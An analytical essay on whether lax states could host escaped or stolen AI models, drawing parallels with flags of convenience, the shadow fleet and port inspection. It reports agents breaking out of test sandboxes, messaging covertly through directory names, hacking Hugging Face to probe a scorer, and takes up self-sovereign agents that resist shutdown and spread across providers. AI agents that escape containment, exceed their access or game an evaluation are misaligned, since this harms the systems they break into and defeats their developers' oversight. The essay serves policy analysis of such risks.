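# Permissive jurisdictions as havens for escaped or uncontrolled AI systems

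## What an escaped AI system would need from a host country

A haven is a place whose law, weakness or policy keeps other states from stopping an activity. Shipowners, tax evaders, unlicensed broadcasters and online criminals have all found havens, some of which lasted for decades, and an AI system might find one too. A trained AI model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run it. An AI system has escaped if its weights are running on hardware that the developer neither controls nor can switch off. The power to stop it would then lie with the host state, the one where the hardware is located, and the system could keep running if that state were unable or unwilling to act.

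### Breaking out, breaking in and getting away

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a software flaw and bring back a hidden string as proof. Each worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access.

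OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the isolation failed. The sandboxes could reach one internal service, a package manager called Artifactory, because agents sometimes need to install software. Agents found that they could leave each other messages there by encoding text in directory names. They also found that Artifactory was connected to the internet and would forward their requests to it. On July 10 an agent collected 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online. A day later agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers through previously unknown flaws, and by July 12 they had administrator-level access, or close to it, on several of its clusters.

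METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI to read the agents' transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve as set. They had already worked out the flags by reverse engineering, but wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

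The model stayed at OpenAI throughout. The agents' commands ran on other companies' servers, but OpenAI's own chips held the weights and did the computation that chose each command. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, writes in the newsletter Hyperdimensional that the agents did not copy their weights or try to obtain replacement computing power, and that somebody could have unplugged the machines as a last resort. When one agent told the others that it was preparing a "safe exfil", it meant to take a dataset related to the test.

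The word "escape" covers at least three different events. An agent can break out of a test environment and reach a network its developer meant to keep from it. It can break into other people's systems. Or a thief or the model itself can copy the weights out, which is called exfiltration, and the weights can then run elsewhere. The July agents did the first two. A developer can end both by switching off its own machines, and foreign governments have no say in that. Only a full escape, in which the weights run elsewhere, raises the question of a haven.

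Between July 13 and July 19, the agents turned back to OpenAI's internal network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI later quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and promised tighter control over access to weights in general. METR's independent review mostly covered July 7 to 13 and excluded the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, so it leaves out the events most relevant to the security of the weights.

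Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as OpenAI, have disclosed that agents got out of cybersecurity tests and attacked real systems, according to *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026). That blog post, written by an AI agent, summarises a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* says the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests models, found two models trying to trick people into putting malware into an open-source project. Accounts of what agents did to government websites differ. Euronews' *Rogue AI agents tried and failed* (2026) reported that attempts on American and Canadian sites failed and that it was unclear who was responsible, while *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) said OpenAI had confirmed access to sites of the US Commerce Department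 and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

In all these cases, agents reached systems they should not have reached. In late October 2026, CNAS was still unsure whether agents could keep themselves running beyond anyone's control, writing that "If sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon." On December 3, Verma (2026) described the summer's events in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* as agents breaking out of evaluations and reaching real systems, and argued that the ability to detect loss of control had not kept pace with what the models can do. That is a reason not to treat a lack of reports as evidence that nothing has happened, especially with theft. A thief who copied a model's weights would have little reason to announce it, and the developer, which would still have its own copy, might not notice the theft.

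### Two kinds of fugitive

In the simpler case, people steal a model's weights and run it themselves. They might be a criminal group, a company or an intelligence service, and the model might obey them perfectly. Other governments have ways to put pressure on the thieves, who have names, bank accounts and perhaps a wish to travel.

A self-sovereign agent answers to no owner, whether or not it breaks the law. Ball takes the term from the AI safety researcher Dawn Song and repeats the traits that she and her co-authors list: the agent decides for itself what to do, obtains and pays for its own computing and other resources, can move its weights and software between providers, and changes its behaviour and tools as conditions change. Ball thinks today's best systems may already have these abilities.

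An agent could escape human control during training, testing or ordinary commercial use. Somebody might also release it on purpose, and Ball reports having met people, some with considerable resources, who intend to do so. *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a paper on such systems, also describes deliberate release. The creators might hope for profit or want an open-ended experiment, and the agent could keep running after they lost interest or disappeared.

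CNAS's *Sovereign Agents*, by Ben Hayum, Janet Egan and Caleb Withers, makes a different distinction. According to Hermes's summary, the report separates a "persistent" agent, which runs outside human control but pursues a fixed goal it could complete, from a "sovereign" one, which pursues its own survival indefinitely. An agent has minimal sovereignty if it can keep its model and computing running and revise its own goals. Expanded sovereignty adds five abilities: acquiring resources, growing a distributed population, coordinating with other agents, resisting shutdown and improving itself.

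The two accounts would classify some cases differently. Ball counts an agent that sells translations, pays its server bill and harms nobody as self-sovereign, and proposes registering such agents rather than banning them. CNAS would presumably call the July agents persistent if they had escaped with their weights while still pursuing an ExploitGym score. The difference matters less for a host country than it seems, because an agent with a trivial goal needs a machine to run on just as much as one trying to survive.

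An escaped AI system would also need money to run. Most software costs almost nothing to run, which is why a computer worm can sit unnoticed on a million home computers. Ball argues that each copy of a large language model, by contrast, needs a lot of computation, and somebody has to pay for the electricity and cooling. He calls this the only intrinsic limit on how far agents can multiply. He expects agents to take online piecework, competition to drive their pay down to subsistence, and many of them to turn to crime because it is more profitable.

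An agent that is good at hacking could steal computing power instead of paying for it, which might get it through a difficult month, though theft seems a poor basis for staying somewhere permanently. The July agents ran code on other companies' servers for days without permission, but running commands takes much less computing power than running the model itself. The model would tie up expensive chips, and their owner would have every reason to investigate.

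### What the host provides

An escaped AI system would most obviously need hardware and power. A large model runs on specialised chips in a building that uses a lot of electricity, and the local police can reach the owners of both the building and the power supply.

An escaped agent needs an internet connection more than a stolen model does. Without one, the agent cannot earn money to pay for what it needs. People with stolen weights may not need a connection. An intelligence service, for example, could run the model on offline computers and lose very little.

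An escaped system would also need a way to receive and make payments. *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes an agent that must earn revenue, receive it, hold it, and spend it on computing, storage and transaction fees. At each step, a bank, exchange or payment network could refuse service. Thieves with a rich sponsor would not need to earn revenue, but they would still have to buy or rent chips.

An escaped system would need legal cover to operate in the host country, because someone has to sign the lease and open the account. A thief can hide behind a shell company, while an AI agent would need its own company, a human front, or a provider that doesn't check who its customers are. Finally, the host can decline to act when a foreign government asks for the machine to be switched off. This takes no effort, which is part of why havens are so common.

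An agent might try to do without a haven by dispersing itself. Ball imagines swarms that are very hard to dismantle because they run across dozens of cloud providers. *Sovereign Agents* (2026), a February paper on decentralised AI that shares its title with the CNAS report, calls the result "diffused accountability", meaning that responsibility for what an agent does is scattered over so many technical layers that ordinary oversight becomes ineffective. Still, each part of such a swarm would sit with a provider that normally obeys its local court. Dispersal would work only if the agent could copy itself faster than court orders arrived, which would not be necessary in a host country that ignored them.

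### Why police stop at the border

A state may pass laws about what people do abroad, and many do, but it may not send its officers into another country to enforce them. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated the rule in 1927 in the *Lotus* case, which arose from a collision between a French and a Turkish ship. The court let Turkey try the French officer, who had come to Istanbul, but held that no state may exercise its power on another's territory unless some rule permits it. An American judge can therefore order an American company to switch off a server in Virginia, but the same order would have no legal force at a data centre in a country that does not recognise it.

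The remaining option is to ask the host country for help. Under a mutual legal assistance treaty, the host's police and courts search the premises or seize the machine at another government's request, following the host's own law. This often takes months. The host can usually refuse if it thinks the request would harm its security or other essential interests, and for searches and seizures it will often insist that the conduct be a crime in both countries.

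The requirement that conduct be a crime in both countries affects stolen weights and self-supporting agents very differently. Stealing weights normally involves breaking into a computer or betraying an employer's secrets, and most countries punish both. But an agent might earn its money honestly and rent its server at the market price. Even if the requesting state has made it a crime to leave such an agent running, it may have no offence to cite under the host's law.

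Extradition, the surrender of a suspect for trial, has a similar condition, and many states do not extradite their own citizens. It also applies only to people. Thieves who run stolen weights risk arrest if they travel abroad, but an AI agent cannot be extradited. If its makers have vanished, there may be no defendant anywhere, only a machine that one government wants another to shut down. International law gives the host some duty to prevent serious harm to other states, but that duty does not give foreign police a right to enter.

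### Hosts that will not, cannot, or charge for it

Governments leave requests for help with an escaped AI system unanswered for different reasons. Some have the police and courts to act but choose not to, perhaps because they are on bad terms with the requesting country or want to use the model themselves. Others might be willing to help but have no investigators who understand the problem, or do not control the town where the servers are. Still others write permissive laws, advertise them, and get part of their income from the fees.

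Frederico, in *The Fugitive Model*, speculates that states competing for investment might offer autonomous agents the right to own property, sign contracts and keep operating, and that agents would then go "regime shopping for operational survival". Frederico compares this to companies, which got legal personality because it was useful for business, not because anyone thought they were moral beings. But a state might not want to host an agent that lives by hacking, since it would antagonize many more people than a tax haven's clients do, possibly including the host.

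The distinction matters in practice. Training and equipment might be enough for a host that is unable to act against an escaped system. A host that sells shelter will compare its fees with its losses from the business, and a host that is unwilling to act may accept large losses to keep refusing.

None of these is the same as light AI regulation, though discussions of AI "going offshore" easily confuse them. According to Görgen, the US president and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a commitment in September 2026 that leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to impose sanctions. This light rule does not make Virginia a good place to hide a stolen model, because American police, courts and cloud companies would still act against one under theft and hacking laws that are not specific to AI. A haven must also withhold this ordinary help in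 stopping a stolen model.

### Nussbaum's offshore argument

In June 2023, before any of these incidents, Brian Nussbaum, a security scholar at the University at Albany, made the best-developed case that AI will find havens. *Offshore* (Nussbaum, 2023) compares AI with laundered money and with ships under foreign flags. The essay does not set the argument out in steps, but it seems to run as follows.

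We assume that governments will regulate AI as it affects their people and economies, and that their rules will differ, so that something illegal in one country is legal in another.

Premise 2: Where rules differ, some firms will split up their business so that each part sits where the law is kindest to it.

Premise 3: Some jurisdictions will compete for this business, because they profit from it.

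Like money, AI moves almost instantly, is hard to find or seize across borders, and takes the cooperation of several countries to investigate.

Premise 5: Capable models will become smaller and cheaper, and will spread from large firms with reputations to lose to smaller ones without.

Conclusion: Controls on AI will leak about as badly as controls on dirty money do.

Nussbaum illustrates the second premise with a firm that wants to sway an election in a neighbouring country. A holding company in Bermuda licenses an algorithm from Ireland, buys training data from a country with weak privacy law, leases a data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to Guernsey. Examples of the third premise include Panama and Liberia, which register a large share of the world's ships and profit from it. Within the United States, Delaware plays a similar role for companies and South Dakota for trusts.

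The first three premises look sound, at least for firms that want to avoid rules. The fifth has held up well. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to soon match the abilities of its July agents.

The fourth premise is the weakest part of the argument because it doesn't distinguish a model's weights from the hardware that runs them. The weights are a file, which can travel like money, but running them takes a building full of chips that stays where it is. A bank balance doesn't depend on a building like that. In Nussbaum's example, everything is paper or data except the data centre in Brazil, which a Brazilian judge could order closed.

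Nussbaum also argues that software should escape regulation more easily than ships do, because it is harder to track. Shipowners manage to escape regulation even though their ships are enormous and easy to track. I do not think the conclusion follows, because shipowners never relied on hiding. A Liberian flag works because other countries accept it as valid and let the ship trade. A fugitive model that was hard to find might well lack this kind of legal recognition.

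Nussbaum's essay also concerns firms that dodge regulation, not escaped AI systems. These firms have customers and lawyers and mostly want to operate legally somewhere, whereas stolen weights are illegal nearly everywhere from the start. That should make hosts harder to find, but it also removes the restraint of having a reputation to protect. Nussbaum expects enforcement to depend on private companies required to check their customers, as banks are, and on international task forces, journalists and whistleblowers, but concedes that it may not work very well.

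Some havens for money or ships lasted and others collapsed, so an analogy with them cannot settle the matter by itself. It is more useful to ask what each haven depended on but could not supply itself, who could withhold it, and whether they did. A chokepoint is an outside service that a haven or its customers cannot do without and that others can refuse to provide.

The events of July 2026 show why the last question matters. The agents depended completely on OpenAI's hardware, which OpenAI could have withheld at any moment. They had rebuilt their message board by July 8, but OpenAI did not begin to stop the test runs until July 19, after an alert about unusual activity. By then, Hugging Face had already publicly disclosed a break-in.

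## Open ship registries and the shadow fleet

A merchant ship that trades abroad needs a nationality. It gets one by registering with a state, called the flag state, which then has primary legal authority over it. Many countries have traditionally registered only ships owned by their own citizens or companies. An open registry accepts foreign owners with few conditions, and critics call its flag a flag of convenience.

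Panama was the first country to open its ship register to foreign owners on a large scale. In 1922 an American company moved two passenger liners, the *Reliance* and the *Resolute*, to the Panamanian flag so that they could serve alcohol during Prohibition. A 1925 law opened the register to foreigners in general. Most later shipowners came chiefly for lower taxes and the freedom to hire cheaper crews from any country.

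Liberia followed with an open registry in 1948. Edward Stettinius, a former US secretary of state, had founded a company to do business there, and his associates helped draft a maritime law for the Liberian government. An American-run firm handled registrations from New York in return for a share of the fees.

LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship register, still gives an American address, in Dulles, Virginia, on the letterhead of its *LEG 113 meeting summary* (2026). The Marshall Islands also leaves the work to a private company, IRI, and Lloyd's List notes that William Gallagher has led that registry for more than 25 years. In both cases, the contractor provides the staff and operates under the state's legal authority. The income comes largely from tonnage fees, which a country can earn without a shipyard or much of a harbour. These fees rise with the size of the ship and, as S&P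 Global reports, usually go to the government.

Three small countries, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, had about 45 percent of the world's shipping capacity on their registers on January 1, 2026. *Maritime and other transport* (2026), a collection of statistics from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, lists 447 million deadweight tons (the weight that ships can carry) for Liberia, 350 million for Panama and 318 million for the Marshall Islands, out of 2.5 billion worldwide. Most of the owners are based elsewhere. Greek companies own more capacity than those of any other country, but ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* counts only 789 ships under the Greek flag, against roughly 5,400 under Liberia's.

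### What a flag protects against

States enforce the law in the territory they control, but no state controls the high seas, so the law of the sea attaches each ship to a state. Under article 92 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a ship must sail under one flag only, and on the high seas it is subject to that state's jurisdiction alone, with a few exceptions such as piracy. Article 94 requires the flag state to exercise effective jurisdiction and control over its ships. A Greek-owned tanker with a Filipino crew and a Liberian flag is therefore under Liberian jurisdiction on the high seas.

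Besides keeping foreign police from boarding, the protection limits how far other states can apply their laws to a ship's business on the high seas. *The Law of the Sea and the International Regulation of Shipping* (Heidar, 2026) gives the example of the *Norstar*, a Panamanian tanker that sold fuel to yachts on the high seas. Italy suspected tax fraud, and Spain arrested the ship in port at Italy's request. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, of which Heidar is president, ruled against Italy. It held that a state can violate the freedom of navigation merely by extending its criminal and customs law to foreign ships' lawful business on the high seas, even if it makes the arrest in port.

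Article 91 lets each state set its own conditions for registering ships, but also provides that "There must exist a genuine link between the State and the ship." The convention defines neither the link nor the consequences of not having one, so the article may not stop states from selling this protection to shipowners who have no other connection to them.

The tribunal dealt with this gap in 1999, in *M/V Saiga (No. 2)*. The *Saiga*, a tanker flying the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, sold fuel to fishing boats off West Africa. Guinea arrested it in October 1997. When Saint Vincent sued, Guinea replied that it did not have to recognise the ship's nationality, because there was no genuine link between the ship and Saint Vincent.

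The judges looked at how governments had drafted the rule. In 1956 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, had proposed the genuine link as a test that a ship would have to pass before other states recognised its nationality. The governments that wrote the 1958 Convention on the High Seas did not adopt that test and instead required flag states to control their ships effectively. The tribunal concluded that the link is meant to make flag states carry out their duties better, and that the lack of a link did not entitle Guinea to disregard the ship's flag.

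The *Saiga*'s provisional registration had expired about six weeks before its arrest, but the tribunal still treated it as a Vincentian ship. In a dissent published with the judgment (ITLOS, 1999), one judge disagreed about the registration and complained that the reasoning was so vague that the judgment lacked transparency.

In 2014 the tribunal confirmed its view in the case of the *Virginia G*, another tanker that sold fuel off West Africa. It held that a genuine link is not a condition for registering a ship, but that the state must control the ship once it is registered. If the flag state neglects this duty, another state may report the facts and ask for an investigation, but it may not treat the flag as void for that reason.

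Critics say these judgments implicitly support flags of convenience. Heidar reports that some now argue the judgments let shadow tankers register with states that are unable or unwilling to police them. He answers that the tribunal decided only that a state may not disregard a ship's flag on its own judgment that the ship has no genuine link to the flag state. It has not decided what else might follow if a flag state cannot control its ships. That is a fair reading, but it offers little help to a coastal state when a suspicious tanker is passing. Ships with weak links to their flag states were not rare in the tribunal's early work. Treves, one of its judges, listed five groups of proceedings apart from those about southern bluefin tuna and a British nuclear plant, and in all five the ships had changed flags and had modest connections with their flag states.

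Governments also tried to define the link by treaty. The United Nations (1986) convention on conditions for registering ships would have required a "satisfactory" part of the crew to be citizens or residents of the flag state. The company that owned the ship would also have needed a base, or at least a representative, in that state, according to *Registration of Ships*, a summary by the international ports association (IAPH).

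The convention could take effect only if at least 40 states with a quarter of the world's tonnage joined, and they never did. The states with the most tonnage probably had little reason to join, since some earned money from open registration and others had shipowners who relied on it. The rule on owners might not have changed much, since a local lawyer could presumably have acted as the representative. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, approved guidelines on registration in April 2026, but Port Technology's *IMO adopts guidelines to tackle false flag operations* points out that no binding international framework governs the subject.

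### Safety under open flags

Critics of open registries have traditionally complained that they shelter dangerous ships. The *Torrey Canyon*, which ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, and the *Amoco Cadiz*, which broke up off Brittany in 1978, both flew the Liberian flag and caused enormous oil spills. These wrecks alone do not show that open registries have a higher accident rate, because a registry with a large share of the world's tankers will have a large share of the tanker wrecks even if its ships are no worse than average.

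The big open registries now do well compared with other flags. The International Chamber of Shipping, a shipowners' association, grades flag states on 19 criteria, including port inspection records and the treaties each state has ratified. Container News' *ICS releases 2025–2026 Flag State Performance Table* reports that the five largest open registers (the Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and Panama) have at most one negative mark each, as do Japan, Greece and Singapore.

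We should discount this a little, because many shipowners chose these flags themselves and a state can ratify a treaty without enforcing it. Port inspections are better evidence, and Panama's results are mixed. Lloyd's List reports that Panama is on the middle, "grey" list of the European inspection group but on the "white" list of the Asia-Pacific one. Panama's maritime authority found that bulk carriers, general cargo ships and tankers more than 15 years old made up over 70 percent of its detained ships between 2023 and mid-2025, and introduced age limits.

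The charge that open registration itself produces bad ships looks out of date, at least for the largest registries. They seem to have improved partly because shipowners will pay for a flag that causes no trouble in port. The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* (2026) describes growth as concentrated among the flags with the best reputations for compliance. The magazine serves the shipping industry, but the tonnage figures are consistent with its account.

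Accepting the wrong customer can also hurt a registry that has a reputation to protect. This gave Western governments a way to pressure registries when they started listing tankers by name.

### Tankers in search of a flag

The shadow fleet consists of ships, mostly old tankers with obscure owners, that carry sanctioned oil or otherwise evade ordinary shipping rules. Much of it serves Russia, and some serves Iran. By December 2026, Britain had sanctioned 655 ships in the Russian shadow fleet and the EU had sanctioned 677, according to EU Insider's *Europe Agrees to Board More Shadow-Fleet Tankers*.

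Many registries remove shadow fleet ships when governments press them to. Panama removed both sanctioned and unsanctioned shadow tankers, and the then chairman of the US Federal Maritime Commission praised it for dropping those in the Iranian trade. Panama's fleet shrank by only 1.9 percent, according to Lloyd's List, and the new age limits for ships may explain some of that.

The tankers then look for another flag. Cameroon's register grew very quickly until international pressure led it to begin its own purge, according to The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions*. Other ships get papers from registries that no government has authorised. *Tackling Fraudulent Registries Together*, an IMO statement published by The Maritime Executive, describes how their operators build convincing websites, pose as agents of maritime administrations and issue forged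 certificates. The Netherlands found two websites that claimed to register ships in Sint Maarten, a Dutch Caribbean territory. Zimbabwe and Kyrgyzstan, which are both landlocked, have had to warn the IMO about misuse of their flags.

Fraudulent ship registration has grown a great deal. IMO's *Legal Committee work on fraudulent registration of ships* dates the first complaint to 2017, when the Democratic Republic of the Congo reported that about 73 ships were using its flag without permission. The IMO's list of falsely flagged ships had reached 470 by the end of 2025. *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (Schuler, 2026) gives 587 for November 2026.

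Some of this increase may come from better reporting, since the IMO marks a ship as falsely flagged only after someone informs it. But a separate count by the data company Kpler also rose, from 157 ships at risk of using fake flags to 354 in the eleven months to October 2026, according to FleetLeaks' *Maritime Risk Soars* (2026). Sanctions appear to be the main cause. Windward, another data company, tracked 275 tankers broadcasting the flag of a fraudulent registry in the second quarter of 2026, and calculated that Western governments had sanctioned around 90 percent of the tankers that use such registries.

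The tanker *Sun*, whose owner and manager are in Turkey, shows how quickly a ship can change flags. A public shipping database lists it as sailing under false flags of Timor-Leste and Benin in 2025. In 2026 its claimed registration was in Cameroon. That August, an Italian patrol ship on an EU naval mission stopped it in the Mediterranean, on a voyage that had apparently begun at the Russian port of Novorossiysk. FleetLeaks' *EU Stops Sixth Shadow Fleet Tanker Suspected of False Flag* (2026) reports that the *Sun* was the sixth tanker the mission had stopped for a flag check since the EU extended the mission's mandate earlier that year.

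A false flag makes other services harder to get. Insurers and ports usually want to see certificates from a classification society, a private body that inspects ships and certifies their condition. Of the 529 ships then on the IMO's list of false-flagged vessels, 356 had no classification society, according to the Company of Master Mariners of Australia's *IMO counts 529 vessels flying false flags*. Ship & Bunker's *IMO Calls for Coordinated Action Against Fraudulent Ship Registries* (2026) warns that fuel suppliers can no longer rely on a certificate of registry and may face sanctions themselves for refuelling a listed ship.

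*UK-Seized Shadow Fleet Tanker Still Laden With Russian Oil* (Schuler, 2026) cites an estimate by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air that sanctioned tankers still carried 69 percent of Russia's seaborne crude exports in October 2026. But the British government says that Western sanctions have made about 200 shadow tankers stop trading or anchor, and that the tankers Britain sanctioned loaded 28 percent less oil in the following year. These accounts can both be true, because sanctions made each ship less useful but Russia used many ships.

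### Boarding a ship without a nationality

A ship that loses its flag loses the protection of article 92. Under article 110, a warship on the high seas may board a foreign merchant ship if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship has no nationality. Article 92 also lets other states treat a ship as stateless if it uses two or more flags according to convenience, as much of the shadow fleet does.

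Article 110 allows the crew of a warship to check a ship's papers but does not settle what they may do if the papers are false. On December 1, 2026, Spanish sailors on an EU mission boarded the *Soufia 1*, an empty tanker under EU sanctions, in the Arabian Sea. They photographed its registration documents, made enquiries, confirmed that it had no valid flag, and then let it go. As gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026) explains, the right to verify a ship's nationality does not automatically include a right to seize it for breaking sanctions. The EU mission hoped its findings might help the authorities at the tanker's next port.

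Lawyers disagree about when a state may apply its own law to a stateless ship. Some hold that any state may do so, because there is no flag state whose rights it could infringe. Others hold that the state also needs some connection with the ship or its conduct, such as an offence it has jurisdiction to prosecute. The United States has long favoured the first view. In December 2025 it seized the tanker *Skipper* off Venezuela, and Guyana confirmed that the ship had been flying the Guyanese flag without being registered there.

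European governments have also seized ships, including more than a dozen suspected shadow tankers in the first eleven months of 2026. Not every seizure depends on the ship being stateless. The *Smyrtos* was flying Cameroon's flag when British marines boarded it in the English Channel on June 14, according to FleetLeaks' *UK Royal Marines Seize Russian-Controlled Tanker* (2026). It had loaded Russian crude at Ust-Luga on the Baltic and was bound for Port Said in Egypt. Britain is holding it as part of an investigation into alleged sanctions breaches.

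In early December the *Smyrtos* was still at anchor off Weymouth with more than 113,000 tons of oil on board. The British government had not said when it would move the ship or who would pay to unload it. As of November 11, Britain had intercepted no other ship under its new boarding powers. Evidently, a navy that stops a tanker in six hours can still be responsible for it six months later, which may help explain why governments have seized so few.

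On December 4, France, Britain and their partners agreed in Paris to carry out more boardings. gCaptain's *More Than 20 Nations Agree to Step Up Boardings* (2026) notes that the agreement creates no new legal authority to seize sanctioned ships and that the United States was not among the listed supporters.

Some owners have already found better protection under Russia's flag. Ukraine warns that more shadow tankers are moving to Russia's register, and the Russian navy has begun to escort some of them, according to EU Insider. These ships have a real nationality, so article 110 no longer gives a warship grounds to check it, and trying to stop one could lead to a confrontation with Russia. Panama gave up its shadow tankers to keep other countries' trust in its flag, but threats to the reputation of Russia's register are unlikely to sway Russia, which wants its oil to reach the market.

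### What a register of AI agents would be worth

A small state could try to register AI agents the way Liberia registers ships. It would charge an annual fee, perhaps use a contractor in Virginia to run the register, and let the agents own property and sign contracts. Dean Ball has proposed registering self-sovereign agents to keep track of them, but a state that wanted the fees could run the same kind of register and ask very few questions.

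Registration would help an agent inside that state. Elsewhere, its value would depend on how far other states, banks and cloud companies chose to recognize it. Other countries respect Liberia's flag because most of the world has joined a treaty that requires it. No such treaty exists for software, and an American court would not have to leave an agent's server running because the agent held a foreign certificate. A state that sold registrations would therefore need to persuade other countries to accept them, and those countries could demand that it exclude stolen models and agents that support themselves through crime.

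Withdrawing recognition might still not shut down an escaped system. Many shadow tankers keep sailing after losing reputable flags, reputable insurers and their classification, because somebody will buy the oil. An AI system with paying customers or a rich sponsor might likewise keep running by paying more for worse services.

The AI system would be safer than a tanker in one respect, because it could work for customers abroad without leaving the country that shelters it. A tanker has to leave a friendly port to earn money, and its route may pass through the Danish straits or the English Channel, where a navy can wait for it. Its protection at sea also depends on its registration, and a warship may board it if the registration is false. A data centre is protected by the territory it stands on and would keep that protection even if it lost any papers it had.

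The comparison is weaker still because weights can be copied. Britain can hold the *Smyrtos* and its cargo in one place, but a government that seizes a server removes only one copy of the weights, and another may already be running in a different country. Ships are also easier to identify because each keeps one IMO number for life, although The Maritime Executive's *Norwegian Shipowners Call on IMO to Address ID Theft of Scrapped Vessels* describes tankers that have taken over the identities of scrapped ships. Weights have no comparable number, and a thief could alter them slightly so that the file no longer matched the original.

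Hardware is the closest equivalent to a tanker because advanced chips, unlike copies of a file, have serial numbers. Governments would probably fall behind if they tried to list and pursue every copy of a stolen model, but they would have a better chance of keeping track of the machines.

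## Inspection of foreign ships in port

A flag state has primary authority over its ships on the high seas, but a ship has to enter a port to load or unload cargo. A port is part of a country's territory, so that country's officials can board a foreign ship there, inspect it and detain it until the owner makes repairs. This practice, called port state control, lets coastal states deal with unsafe ships without waiting for the flag state to act.

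### From the *Amoco Cadiz* to the Paris Memorandum

On March 2, 1978, several western European maritime authorities signed a memorandum in The Hague on checking living and working conditions aboard foreign ships. Two weeks later, the *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground after its steering gear failed. Deutsche Flagge's *History • Mission* page puts the spill at more than 220,000 tons of crude oil and lists poor monitoring of the ship's condition and inadequate crew training among the causes.

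After a public outcry, European governments negotiated a broader agreement that also covered safety and pollution. Fourteen countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control in January 1982, and it took effect that July. The group that runs it, the Paris MoU, suspended Russia in May 2022 and now has 27 active members, which cover Canada and most of coastal Europe.

Other regions copied the system. The European Maritime Safety Agency's page *Regional Memoranda of Understanding* lists eight more agreements, including the Tokyo MoU for Asia and the Pacific and others for the Black Sea, the Caribbean and the Indian Ocean. The United States runs its own inspections.

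A treaty normally binds only the states that join it, so a flag state might try to attract shipowners by staying out of the safety conventions. Section 2.4 of the Paris MoU's *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* (1982) removes much of that advantage. It requires members to give "no more favourable treatment" to ships whose flag state has not joined a convention. Such a ship lacks the convention's certificates, so it gets a more detailed inspection, and the officer follows the same procedures as for any other ship. If it falls short, the port state restricts it until it reaches a comparable level of safety. The flag state can still reject the convention, but its ships must meet the standard to trade in Europe.

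### From risk profile to ban

Members originally aimed to inspect a quarter of the individual ships that called at their ports. *New Inspection Regime* (2010), a circular from the ship insurer UK P&I Club, describes the system that replaced this target. Members now share the work of inspecting every ship that visits the region, and they inspect risky ships more often.

Each ship gets a risk profile, which a computer recalculates daily. In the memorandum as amended to 2018, an oil tanker, gas carrier, chemical tanker, bulk carrier or passenger ship gets two points for its type. Any ship more than 12 years old gets one point. A flag on the black list adds one or two points, a poorly rated management company adds two, and a poorly rated certifying organisation adds one. Two or more detentions in the past 36 months add one point. A ship with five points is high risk.

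A 20-year-old oil tanker under Cameroon's flag would therefore get two points for its type, one for its age and two for its flag, making it high risk even if inspectors had never found anything wrong with it. Under Panama's flag it would get only three points. It still could not easily become a low-risk ship, because that requires a clean recent record, a highly rated company and certifier, and a white-list flag whose state has undergone an IMO audit.

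A ship's risk profile determines when it is next inspected. The Paris MoU's *Selection scheme* sets the interval at 5 to 6 months for high-risk ships, 10 to 12 for standard ones and 24 to 36 for low-risk ones. Inspectors may board a ship once this window opens and must do so once it closes. A collision on the way to port or a report from another member can trigger an earlier inspection. Members must also inspect any ship they cannot identify in their database.

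On board, the officer checks the ship's certificates and its general condition, including the engine room and the crew's accommodation, and looks more closely if there are clear grounds. High-risk ships get a longer inspection from the start. The officer records each failure to meet a convention as a deficiency. Many deficiencies are fairly minor, but if one is clearly hazardous to safety, health or the environment, the port state detains the ship until the hazard is gone. If the port cannot do the repair, the state lets the ship sail to a suitable yard. The owner has to pay for the inspection before the ship can leave, and an appeal does not suspend the detention.

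The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports 16,474 inspections in 2025. Officers found deficiencies in 60 percent of them and detained the ship in 688 (4.18 percent). Fire safety was the largest category of deficiencies.

A ship that is repeatedly detained can be banned from the whole region. The ban follows a third detention within 36 months for a ship under a black-list flag, or within 24 months for one under a grey-list flag. The Paris MoU's *Refusal of Access (Banning) Procedure and Notification Checklist* sets the first ban at a minimum of three months and the second at a minimum of 12. The third lasts at least 24 months and becomes permanent unless the ship has a white-list flag, a highly rated management company and recognised certifiers by then. Members also ban ships that sail without meeting the conditions of their release or skip an agreed visit to a repair yard.

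The group issued 19 bans in 2025 and 45 over three years, 33 of them for repeated detentions. Ships under white-list flags have been exempt from bans for repeated detentions, but *Directive (EU) 2024/3099* (2024) requires EU countries to end the exemption by July 2027.

All of this depends on THETIS, a shared database that EMSA maintains. It holds each ship's port calls, inspections and risk profile, so an officer in Gdansk can see what a colleague in Lisbon found. An owner cannot escape a ban by switching the ship to a better flag after the last detention. A member that learns a banned ship has changed its name or management company must tell the state that imposed the ban, which then informs the other members.

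### How a flag gets on the black list

The Paris MoU grades flag states by how often its members detained their ships over the previous three years. It allows a detention rate of 7 percent, or p = 0.07. For a flag with N inspections, the two limits are:

Black limit = Np + 0.5 + 1.645√(Np(1−p))

White limit = Np − 0.5 − 1.645√(Np(1−p))

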